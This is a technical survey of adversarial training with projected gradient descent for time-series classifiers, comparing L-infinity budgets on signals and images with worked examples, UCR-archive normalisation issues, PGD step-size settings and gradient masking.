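# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent for time-series classifiers, compared with image classifiers, under an L-infinity threat model

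## Background: signal classifiers, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches within a fixed limit for the change to each input that most increases the classifier's current error, and the classifier learns to label the changed input correctly. Researchers developed the method on images and have since applied it to time series, which are measurements in time order, such as heart traces, radio signals and machine sensor readings. The standard version searches with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps, and limits how far any single value of the input may move.

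### Time-series classifiers

A time-series classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of FordA, a dataset from a 2008 competition. Each input consists of 500 measurements of engine noise, and the classifier predicts whether a part of the car shows a certain symptom. It returns two probabilities that add up to one and predicts the class with the larger probability. A series may also have several channels. For example, a motion sensor that records acceleration along three axes for 500 time steps yields 1,500 numbers, and the classifier processes the three channels together.

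The usual networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides learned filters, which are short rows of weights, along the series, and each filter responds where the local shape of the signal matches it. In an image network the filters are small squares that move in two directions. Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *InceptionTime*, call time-series classification essentially the same problem as image classification, "just with one less dimension". The fully convolutional network (FCN) stacks three convolutional layers, averages their output over time and computes the class probabilities from the averages. The residual network (ResNet) has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. InceptionTime runs filters of 10, 20 and 40 time steps side by side. It averages the predictions of five networks that differ only in their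 random starting weights, because the accuracy of a single network varied considerably between training runs. That variation is also a reason for caution about comparisons of training methods based on one run.

### The UCR archive

Most methods for classifying single-channel time series are tested on the UCR archive of the University of California, Riverside. The archive grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018). Each dataset has a fixed split into training and test series so that other researchers can reproduce results exactly. The curators z-normalised the older datasets, shifting and rescaling the series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The UEA archive, which covers series with several channels, opened in 2018 with 30 datasets, according to *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*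 (2026).

The datasets are small by the standards of image research. Beef, a set of meat spectra, has 30 training and 30 test series, so each test series accounts for more than three percentage points of accuracy. MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset used in much of the early work on adversarial examples, has 60,000 training images.

Many of the datasets are also not signals in the ordinary sense. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 to their origins and found 49 whose values follow an order other than time, such as the wavelengths of a spectrum or the points along an outline. In 52 datasets, predicting the label has no real-world use. Three of these, for example, use recordings made to detect bleeding in pigs, but the label is which of 52 pigs produced the recording. In 41 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set. All 200 heartbeats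 in ECG200 come from one recording of one patient, so the dataset cannot test heart diagnosis across patients. Only 38 datasets, including FordA, combine a real task with data sampled over time. The archive is still useful for comparing two training methods on the same data, which is how most of the studies of adversarial training use it, but an average over the whole archive is weak evidence about sensors in service.

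### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, to make a classifier get it wrong. Without a limit, an attacker could change the classifier's answer by replacing the whole signal. The L-infinity norm measures the size of an alteration as the largest absolute change to any single value. If an attacker adds 0.10, −0.04 and 0.07 to three measurements, the L-infinity norm of the alteration is 0.10. The attacker's budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest norm allowed. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker may therefore change all 500 values of a FordA series, each by up to 0.1 in either direction.

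A full threat model also states what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can compute how a small change in each input value affects the network's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights, but definitions differ on what else the attacker may have. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, quote a definition in which the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure, but in their own experiments they gave the attacker only the labels that the classifier returned.

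The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. It needs one formula:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original series, y its label, θ the weights of the network and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each value of the series, and the sign of that entry shows whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. In a single step, FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

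Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If the attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the length of the input, even though the L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε. With ε = 0.1, the score can move by 2.4m for a series of 24 values and by 50m for a series of 500. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

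Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack can overstate a classifier's robustness, because a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the weak one missed within the same budget.

### The min-max objective

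Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the average loss on the training inputs is low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this aim with another, which has become the usual definition of adversarial training. For an L-infinity budget it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

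The inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem, holds the network fixed and looks for the alteration δ to a training series x that makes the loss as large as possible within the budget. For a FordA recording, that means finding 500 changes, none larger than ε, that together push the network furthest from the correct diagnosis. The outer minimisation, which is the trainer's problem, adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on these worst cases. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two. It attacks a batch of series, updates the network on the altered batch with the original labels, and then attacks the updated network afresh, because the earlier adversarial examples may no longer fool it.

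The objective is attractive because if the loss is small at the worst δ in the budget, it is small at all the others, and no permitted attack can succeed. But nobody can exactly solve the inner problem of finding the worst δ for a network of realistic size. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained against FGSM, which approximates the solution in one step. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which searches more thoroughly. Random noise is a poor substitute for either, because random changes mostly cancel out. On handwritten digits, a network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise misclassified at least 86% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for one that they trained on FGSM examples.

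The objective also assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class, since the trainer keeps the label y for the altered input. A person can check this for a photograph by looking at it, but few people can check it for engine noise or an infrared spectrum.

### The vulnerability of time-series classifiers

By 2019 there was a large literature on attacking image classifiers and very little on attacking time-series classifiers. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues knew of only one earlier study, which had fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset. They ran two existing image attacks, FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), on the 85 datasets in the 2015 UCR archive. For each dataset they trained a ResNet on the standard training series and attacked it on the test series with a budget of 0.1, a value borrowed from image research. BIM, which is closely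 related to PGD, repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and clips the result back into the budget each time. The researchers then tested the series altered against the ResNet on an FCN that had not been used in the attack.

Accuracy fell by an average of 43.2 percentage points under FGSM and 56.9 under BIM. The table below uses the per-dataset results released with the code for *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, as copied by the software index ecosyste.ms. The averages in the first row are computed from that copy, which gives a slightly smaller drop for BIM than the paper does.

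| Dataset | ResNet, clean | ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, BIM | FCN, clean | FCN, on ResNet's BIM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 85 datasets | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% | 81.4% | 38.5% |
| FordA (engine noise, 500 values) | 91.8% | 33.9% | 21.6% | 90.1% | 57.3% |
| TwoLeadECG (heartbeats) | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 100.0% | 5.2% |
| Coffee (spectra) | 100.0% | 50.0% | 35.7% | 100.0% | 64.3% |
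| ItalyPowerDemand (24 values) | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 96.1% | 89.6% |
| Two_Patterns (simulated) | 100.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 86.8% | 82.6% |
| DiatomSizeReduction (outlines) | 30.1% | 46.7% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 57.8% |

On FordA, the network's accuracy ends up well below the 50% that random guessing would achieve on a balanced two-class problem, so the attack steers most series to the wrong class. The effect varies widely between datasets. The attack barely affects ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series in the collection. This fits the linear case, where an attacker with fewer values to change can do less. The attack also has little effect on simulated datasets such as Two_Patterns. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that the classes in these datasets, which people designed to look distinct, may lie too far apart for a budget of 0.1.

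The attacks raised accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction, which can be explained by how they were constructed. They pushed each series away from the label the network had predicted, without using the true label. The network was wrong on about seven in ten series before the attacks, and pushing a series away from a wrong label will sometimes change the prediction to the correct one.

The results also depended on the attack. As the perturbation budget increased on FordA, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM became less effective, probably because its single large step overshoots inputs that the network would misclassify. A defence tested only with FGSM can therefore seem much more robust than it is.

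Karim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They trained a second network to produce the alterations and found adversarial examples on all 42 UCR datasets they tried, including some against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradients for an attack to use. Later researchers accept that the classifiers are vulnerable but have doubts about the attacks borrowed from image classification. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) argues that iterative attacks make changes that are easy to notice in a plotted signal, and *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) argues that the image methods were adopted without considering the particular characteristics of time series. *GENADA* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of attack, still lists FGSM and PGD among the standard baselines.

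### Two meanings of transfer

The last column of the table shows transferability, meaning that an adversarial example made to fool one network often fools another with different weights and a different design. FCN lost 42.8 points on average to BIM examples made against ResNet, though the effect was far stronger on TwoLeadECG than on FordA. A black-box attacker can therefore build a substitute network, attack it, and send the resulting examples to the real target.

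Whether adversarial training transfers from images to signals is a separate question. To test it, a researcher trains a network on signals using the min-max objective, attack and training schedule from image work, but none of the altered images or trained weights. (Reusing trained weights on a new dataset is transfer learning.) The method transfers if the network's robust accuracy, under a strong attack at a stated perturbation budget, is clearly higher than that of an ordinarily trained network, and if the loss of clean accuracy is tolerable.

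Evaluating adversarial training requires both clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, measured under attack, but early work did not always report both. Ismail Fawaz's thesis, *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020), tested adversarial training on UCR data as a way to improve clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training gave significantly lower clean accuracy than AdvProp, a variant from image research that normalises clean and altered inputs separately inside the network. AdvProp did not significantly improve on non-adversarial training, although it had done so on images. The trial did not measure robust accuracy for either method. More recent studies report both accuracies, among them *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which applies PGD training to a classifier of accelerator signals.

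## What an L-infinity budget means for a signal

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked the UCR datasets with a budget of 0.1, while much image work uses 8/255. Neither number can be interpreted without knowing the scale of the input. All digital photographs share one scale, but the scale of a signal depends on the sensor, the units and any rescaling before training.

### The missing range limit

A digital photograph usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 (no light) to 255 (the brightest value the format can hold). Researchers divide by 255 to scale the values to between 0 and 1. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range, whichever camera took the picture.

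The range also restricts the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which retested more than 50 defended image classifiers, requires every value of an adversarial image to stay between 0 and 1 as well as within the budget. An attack therefore cannot make a black pixel darker.

Sensor values, unlike pixel values, have no fixed scale. Suppose a heartbeat peaks at 1 millivolt. A budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the peak if the file is in millivolts, but 100 times the peak if the file is in volts. Sensors do saturate, but the saturation value differs between devices and changes if the data is later rescaled.

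Researchers who work on signals therefore tend to drop the range condition. They z-normalise the data and state the budget in standard deviations. For example, a benchmark of image defences on pen-tablet handwriting uses a budget of 0.3 standard deviations.

Without a range condition, an attack may produce impossible values for some signals, such as a negative pedestrian count or negative household power consumption. The attack is also somewhat stronger than an image attack of the same relative size, because its perturbed values are not clipped at the ends of the range.

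### Converting budgets to a common scale

Dividing the budget by the standard deviation σ of the data gives a relative budget, r = ε/σ, that does not depend on units. Engineers usually express the same comparison as a signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the alteration, in decibels. The power of a signal that averages zero is the mean of its squared values, σ². If the attack moves every value up or down by the full budget, the power of the alteration is ε². The ratio is then:

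$$10\log_{10}\frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2} \;=\; 20\log_{10}\frac{1}{r}\ \text{ decibels}$$

A higher ratio means a weaker attack. At 20 decibels (dB), the signal has 100 times the power of the alteration, and each value moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. Halving the budget raises the ratio by about 6 dB. The formula holds for FGSM, but PGD may change some values by less than the limit, which would make the true ratio a little higher.

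The table applies the formula to three image datasets and to z-normalised signals. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The image budgets come from Croce and Hein's tests. The image standard deviations are the usual normalisation constants for these datasets, averaged over the colour channels and rounded.

| Input | Budget ε | Standard deviation σ | r = ε/σ | Ratio |
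|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 18 dB |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 23 dB |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.2 dB |
| z-normalised signal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 10.5 dB |
| z-normalised signal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 dB |

The same ε therefore allows perturbations of different sizes on images and signals, relative to the standard deviation of the data. A budget of 0.3 is almost a full standard deviation on MNIST but only 0.3 of one on a z-normalised signal. Matching the usual CIFAR-10 attack on a z-normalised signal would take a budget of about 0.125, and matching the usual ImageNet attack would take about 0.07.

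The budget of 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues took from image research lies between those two values, so their attack was about as strong as is usual for photographs. But on CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 would be 0.4 standard deviations, or 8 dB, which is four times as large relative to the data as it is on their time series.

The difference affects any comparison of robust accuracy. If one classifier keeps 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and another keeps 40% on signals at 0.3, the second was tested against an attack about 2.4 times as large in relative terms. The larger attack, rather than anything about signals, may explain its lower accuracy.

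### Limits of the conversion

The ratio puts budgets for different datasets on one scale, but it does not predict which dataset will be harder to defend, because the size of an alteration is only loosely related to the harm it does. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.2 dB, so the alteration has about as much power as the digit itself. That would ruin most signals, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. A black pixel stays at or below 0.3 and a white one at or above 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 recovers the digit. Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 88.5% for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at this budget, but only 44.0% for the same group's CIFAR-10 network at 18 dB, where the alteration is much smaller relative to the image.

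The ratio also depends on whether the standard deviation is calculated over the whole dataset or for each series. Suppose that half the series in a dataset have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 2, all with a mean of zero. The standard deviation of the whole dataset is about 1.46. If a researcher normalises every series by that figure and sets ε to 0.1, the nominal ratio is 20 dB, but the ratio is 10.7 dB for the quiet series and 22.7 dB for the loud ones. If the researcher normalises each series separately with the same ε, the ratio is 20 dB for all of them.

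The table's image rows use dataset-wide figures, so they hide the same kind of variation. For a low-contrast photograph with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard CIFAR-10 attack gives 10 dB rather than 18 dB. Comparisons with individually normalised signals are therefore only approximate.

The signal power in the table includes only variation around the mean. If it also included the average brightness of a photograph, the CIFAR-10 figure would rise from 18 to about 25 dB. Including the mean would make no difference for z-normalised signals, because their mean is zero.

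The signal-to-perturbation ratio also doesn't measure how visible a change is. A perturbation that alternates between plus and minus 0.1 standard deviations at every step is easy to see on a smooth curve and hard to see on a noisy one, although the ratio is 20 dB in both cases. Some researchers conclude that the L-infinity norm is the wrong limit for signals. Input length matters too. In the linear case described by Goodfellow and colleagues, the same L-infinity budget can change the output more when the input has more values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while a series in ItalyPowerDemand has 24.

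### Which UCR datasets are z-normalised

If every series in a dataset has a standard deviation of one, ε converts directly into decibels. The 85 older UCR datasets should meet this condition, but some of the newer ones do not. Dau, Keogh and colleagues left the 43 datasets added in 2018 as the donors supplied them, normalised or not, according to the guide that comes with the data, *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (2018).

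The curators had a practical reason for normalising the older data, which Dau and colleagues illustrate with GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements that they took from video of actors. A classifier that used the absolute height of the hand would do slightly better on the existing recordings but fail on new ones if the camera zoomed in or an actor wore higher heels. Normalising each series removes such differences in offset and scale. It also ties the attacker's budget to the scale of each series, since a budget of 0.1 after normalisation is a tenth of that series' standard deviation in the original units.

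Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used only the older 85 datasets, so a budget of 0.1 meant roughly the same relative attack on each. This does not hold for the full archive. Han applied a budget of ±0.1 to all 128 datasets in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, and the experimental description includes no normalisation step.

If the datasets were not rescaled, the attacks differed greatly in strength. Values in the gesture dataset GestureMidAirD2 run into the hundreds. With a standard deviation of, say, 30, a budget of 0.1 would give a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 50 dB, which is close to no attack. In PLAID, a dataset of electrical appliances, some series reach into the hundreds and others stay below about 0.02. For the smaller series, the budget would be five times the height of the signal. Robust accuracy averaged over such a mixture would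 be hard to interpret.

Other researchers disagree about how many of the datasets are raw. In *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)*, Haney, Lahouel and colleagues (2026) selected 85 datasets from the old and new parts of the archive and had to normalise nine of them. The nine include three newer versions of GunPoint and three sets of muscle recordings. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) counts only two raw datasets among the 112 it covers.

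The two counts are hard to reconcile. Haney and colleagues and *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* both left out datasets with missing values or unequal-length series, so the larger selection should contain all nine raw datasets in the smaller one.

A dataset may also be incorrectly normalised. In a correctly z-normalised dataset, the squared values of every series add up to the same total. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this total differs between the classes in ECG200, and that the total alone is enough to classify the heartbeats perfectly. It is safest to compute the mean and standard deviation of every series before choosing a budget, and to report both.

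### Quiet and loud channels

When a signal has several channels, the same L-infinity budget can be small for one channel and large for another. Suppose a machine has two sensors whose readings have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and the attacker may change any value by up to 0.1. On the first channel, the largest change is a twentieth of a standard deviation, which gives a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 26 dB. On the second, it is a full standard deviation, or 0 dB, which is enough to hide much of the signal. A classifier that relies on the second channel will look fragile, and adversarial training may teach it to ignore that channel even if the channel is informative.

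The remedy is to give each channel c its own budget in proportion to its standard deviation σ_c. The condition on the alteration δ at time t then becomes:

$$\max_{t,c}\; \frac{|\delta_{t,c}|}{\sigma_c} \;\le\; r$$

This is the same as normalising each channel separately and applying one budget to all of them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink and colleagues make both points about a classifier at CERN that reads two beam-loss monitors together. They set separate budgets on the original signals because the variance differs between channels, and they note that a single limit is sufficient after normalisation. (If the normalisation is itself part of the system under attack, further complications arise.)

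Scaling the budget to the signal is not always the right choice. Fink and colleagues derived part of their budgets from the standard deviation of the electronic noise in each channel, because they wanted the alterations to resemble disturbances that could really occur. Noise may not track signal strength, since a channel with a strong signal may have little electronic noise and a weak one may be mostly noise. If two sensors share wiring and pick up the same interference, an equal absolute budget may be more realistic. Scaling to the signal makes studies easier to compare, but scaling to the noise is more informative about a particular machine.

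### Budgets relative to signal power

A radio receiver may pick up a strong signal from a nearby transmitter and then a faint one from far away, so its inputs can differ greatly in power. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, studied networks that identify how a transmitter has encoded its data. They argue for a fixed signal-to-perturbation ratio instead of a fixed ε, because the same change is easier to notice in a weak signal than in a strong one.

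The L-infinity norm still limits each attack, but the budget now scales with the signal's amplitude. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 20 dB, a signal with a typical amplitude of 2 gets a budget of 0.2, and a signal with a typical amplitude of 0.01 gets 0.001. A fixed budget of 0.1 would give a ratio of 26 dB for the first signal and −20 dB for the second, where the perturbation would have 100 times the power of the signal.

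Differences in budget that look minor can change a result considerably. Maroto and colleagues tested ratios of 25, 20 and 15 dB, which correspond to relative budgets of about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.18. On a standard radio dataset, a network's accuracy fell from 58.6% without an attack to 44.4%, 32.5% and 16.8% respectively.

The 20 dB benchmark was chosen after tests of FGSM on the cleanest signals in the dataset, whose power was 18 dB above the background noise. At 20 dB below the signal, the attack added less power than the noise already present. Random noise needed about 28 dB more power than the attack, or roughly 600 times as much, to cause a similar loss of accuracy.

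Relative budgets also appear outside radio. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes tests on spin-rate and friction signals in which a setting of 0.01 allows noise of up to 1% of the signal's amplitude.

The percentages in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* are relative to amplitude, so they need converting to standard deviations before comparison with the budgets above. For a sine wave, 1% of the amplitude is 1.4% of the standard deviation, or 37 dB below it.

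A relative budget can still be too large for the task. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) recommend limiting alterations relative to signal energy. They trained a network on PGD examples at 20 dB, a relative budget of 0.1, which is the same as in the attacks on the UCR archive. The network became more robust overall but could no longer distinguish QAM16 from QAM64, two encodings that represent data as points on a grid, with 16 and 64 points respectively. Maroto and colleagues believe the alterations were strong enough to turn one encoding into the other, making the original label incorrect.

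## How PGD searches for the worst perturbation of a signal

Once a researcher sets the budget, the attack has to find the permitted change that raises the classifier's loss the most. There are too many candidates to try one by one, so PGD follows the slope of the loss upward in small steps. If the search is poor, the classifier trains on examples that are too easy, and tests overstate its robust accuracy.

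### The algorithm

Besides ε, the person running PGD chooses a step size α, a number of steps K and a number of restarts. For a series x with true label y, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a random offset between −ε and ε for every value of the series and add it. Some versions skip this and start from the series itself.
2. Run the network on the altered series and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the value at each time step (in each channel, if there are several).
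3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
5. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from its original, clip it back to the limit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the count reaches K.
7. Start again from a new random offset for each restart, and keep the altered series with the highest loss.

If δ is the whole alteration so far, steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula:

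$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The algorithm discards the size of the gradient because the L-infinity norm limits each value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attack gains by changing all of them, including those with little influence. The L2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. Under an L2 limit, the attack does better to make its largest changes where the gradient is largest.

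The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly wrong, since the attack increases the loss. Maroto and colleagues call it projected gradient ascent in *SafeAMC*. Their formula omits the sign function, which would make the length of each step depend on the size of the gradient. Croce and Hein give the version that uses the sign of the gradient as the standard one for L-infinity attacks.

### A four-value example

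A linear classifier with weights (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3) and a bias of −0.9 gives the series (1, −1, 1, −1) a score of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.3. The series is classified correctly if its score is positive. The usual loss for a score s in a two-class problem is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which grows as the score falls. To raise the loss, the attack must lower the values with positive weights and raise those with negative weights.

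Starting from the series itself, a step of 0.1 gives (0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9) and a score of 0.18. The second step lowers the score to 0.06 and the third to −0.06, which is the wrong label. A budget of 0.3 allows all three steps. With a budget of 0.1, clipping cancels every step after the first, and the score stays at 0.18. (The alteration only shrinks the series, so it would have no effect on a classifier that z-normalises each input first.)

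A random start can delay the attack. The table shows two PGD runs with a budget of 0.3 and the same step size, one starting from the unperturbed series and the other from an unfavorable random offset.

| Steps taken | Score, no random start | Offset after a random start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2) | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.18 | (0.1, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1) | 0.33 |
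| 2 | 0.06 | (0.0, 0.3, −0.3, 0.0) | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.06 | (−0.1, 0.3, −0.3, 0.1) | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.06 | (−0.2, 0.3, −0.3, 0.2) | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.06 | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) | −0.06 |

Both runs end at the same point, because a linear score has only one worst alteration. For weights w and any alteration δ within the budget,

$$|w\cdot\delta| \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

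The attack reaches this bound when every value moves by the full ε in the harmful direction, so the largest change in a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues write the same quantity as ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of weights. The absolute weights here add up to 1.2, so a budget of 0.1 moves the score by 0.12 and a budget of 0.3 moves it by 0.36. The score starts at 0.3, so it reaches zero at a budget of 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, and no smaller budget can flip the label.

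Random noise would rarely produce such an alteration. If each value moves by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, the label flips about once in 860 tries.

On a linear classifier, one FGSM step of the full budget does as well as PGD because the signs of the gradient never change. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the perturbation, and its signs can flip. PGD recomputes the signs at each step, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point. Restarts help in a network because different starting points can lead to different local maxima of the loss.

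### Step size and reach

PGD takes K steps of size α, so it can move each value in the signal by at most K·α. Without a random start, each value begins at its original, and K·α must be at least ε for PGD to use the full budget. *GENADA* gives the same condition as a step size of at least ε/K. With a random start, a value may begin at one end of its allowed range and need to reach the other, a distance of 2ε, so K·α must be at least 2ε to guarantee that PGD can reach every perturbation in the budget.

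| Attack | Steps K | Step size α | K·α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-tablet handwriting benchmark, testing | 100 | 0.02ε | 2ε |
| Radio signals in *SafeAMC*, training | 7 | 0.36ε | 2.52ε |
| Radio signals in *SafeAMC*, testing | 20 | 0.125ε | 2.5ε |

All three settings satisfy the stricter condition. The handwriting benchmark meets it exactly, with steps of 0.006 for a budget of 0.3. It runs each attack from 10 random starts, for a total of 1,000 gradient computations per series. The radio study covers nearly the same distance in training and testing but takes smaller steps in testing. These follow a curved loss more closely but require almost three times as many gradient computations. The training attack in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* takes 40 steps of 0.0005, which may not reach its budget of ε = 0.1.

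Comparing ε values across papers needs care because ε does not always bound the total perturbation. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, ε is the size of one step of the iterative attack, and the formula has no clipping, so ten steps could move a value by 10ε.

PGD can search poorly even when its steps are able to cover the whole allowed range. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained image networks, with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best value they found. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The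 user sets only the number of steps. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for detecting attacks on time-series classifiers and choosing resilient models, includes Auto-PGD among the white-box attacks it describes.

### Gradient masking

PGD also fails when the gradient contains no useful information. In gradient masking, a defence looks strong because it makes the attack's gradients uninformative, even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget.

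Suppose we multiply the four-value classifier's score by 1,000, so that 0.3 becomes 300. Every decision stays the same, and a budget of 0.25 still brings the score to zero. But the gradient of the loss now contains a factor of about e⁻³⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD takes no step and the classifier appears perfectly robust.

Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, lowered accuracy only to 79.7%, while other attacks at the same budget lowered it to 40.2%. Cross-entropy failed because the network's logits, the raw class scores from which it computes probabilities, were very large. Dividing the logits by a constant made plain PGD far more effective.

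They therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

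The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy across 43 image networks was 54.8% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. With the DLR loss, it was 50.5% and 48.5%. A study that tunes the step size but tests only with cross-entropy may therefore miss the larger source of error.

Randomised defences cause a different problem. They add random noise to the classifier's input or layers, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Suppose one entry of the gradient averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. If the variation is normally distributed, a single computation gives the right sign about 58% of the time, and an average over 20 gives it about 81% of the time. PGD should follow the average gradient, since the attacker wants a perturbation that works whatever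 noise the classifier draws next. When Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and combined several attacks, robust accuracy fell below the published figure for all nine randomised settings they tested, in one case from 52.8% to 26.3%.

### Recurrent networks and long series

Gradients can also fade without any defence. A recurrent network processes a series one time step at a time and carries a state forward, and many such networks classify the series from the final state. The gradient for an early value has to pass back through every later state, which multiplies together one factor per time step:

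$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \;=\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_n}\left(\prod_{j=i}^{n-1}\frac{\partial s_{j+1}}{\partial s_j}\right)\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i}$$

If backpropagation through each time step shrinks the gradient to 0.9 of its size, about 8% remains after 24 time steps. After 1,000, the gradient is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number and rounds to zero, so its sign no longer gives the attack a direction.

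Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, observed this on raw audio, in networks that classify how a person speaks rather than what they say. Even with LSTM layers, which are recurrent layers with gates that help retain information, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 points of a recording, so a gradient attack could usefully alter only the end. They switched to a convolutional substitute model, which has no such chain of states, and relied on its adversarial examples also working against other models.

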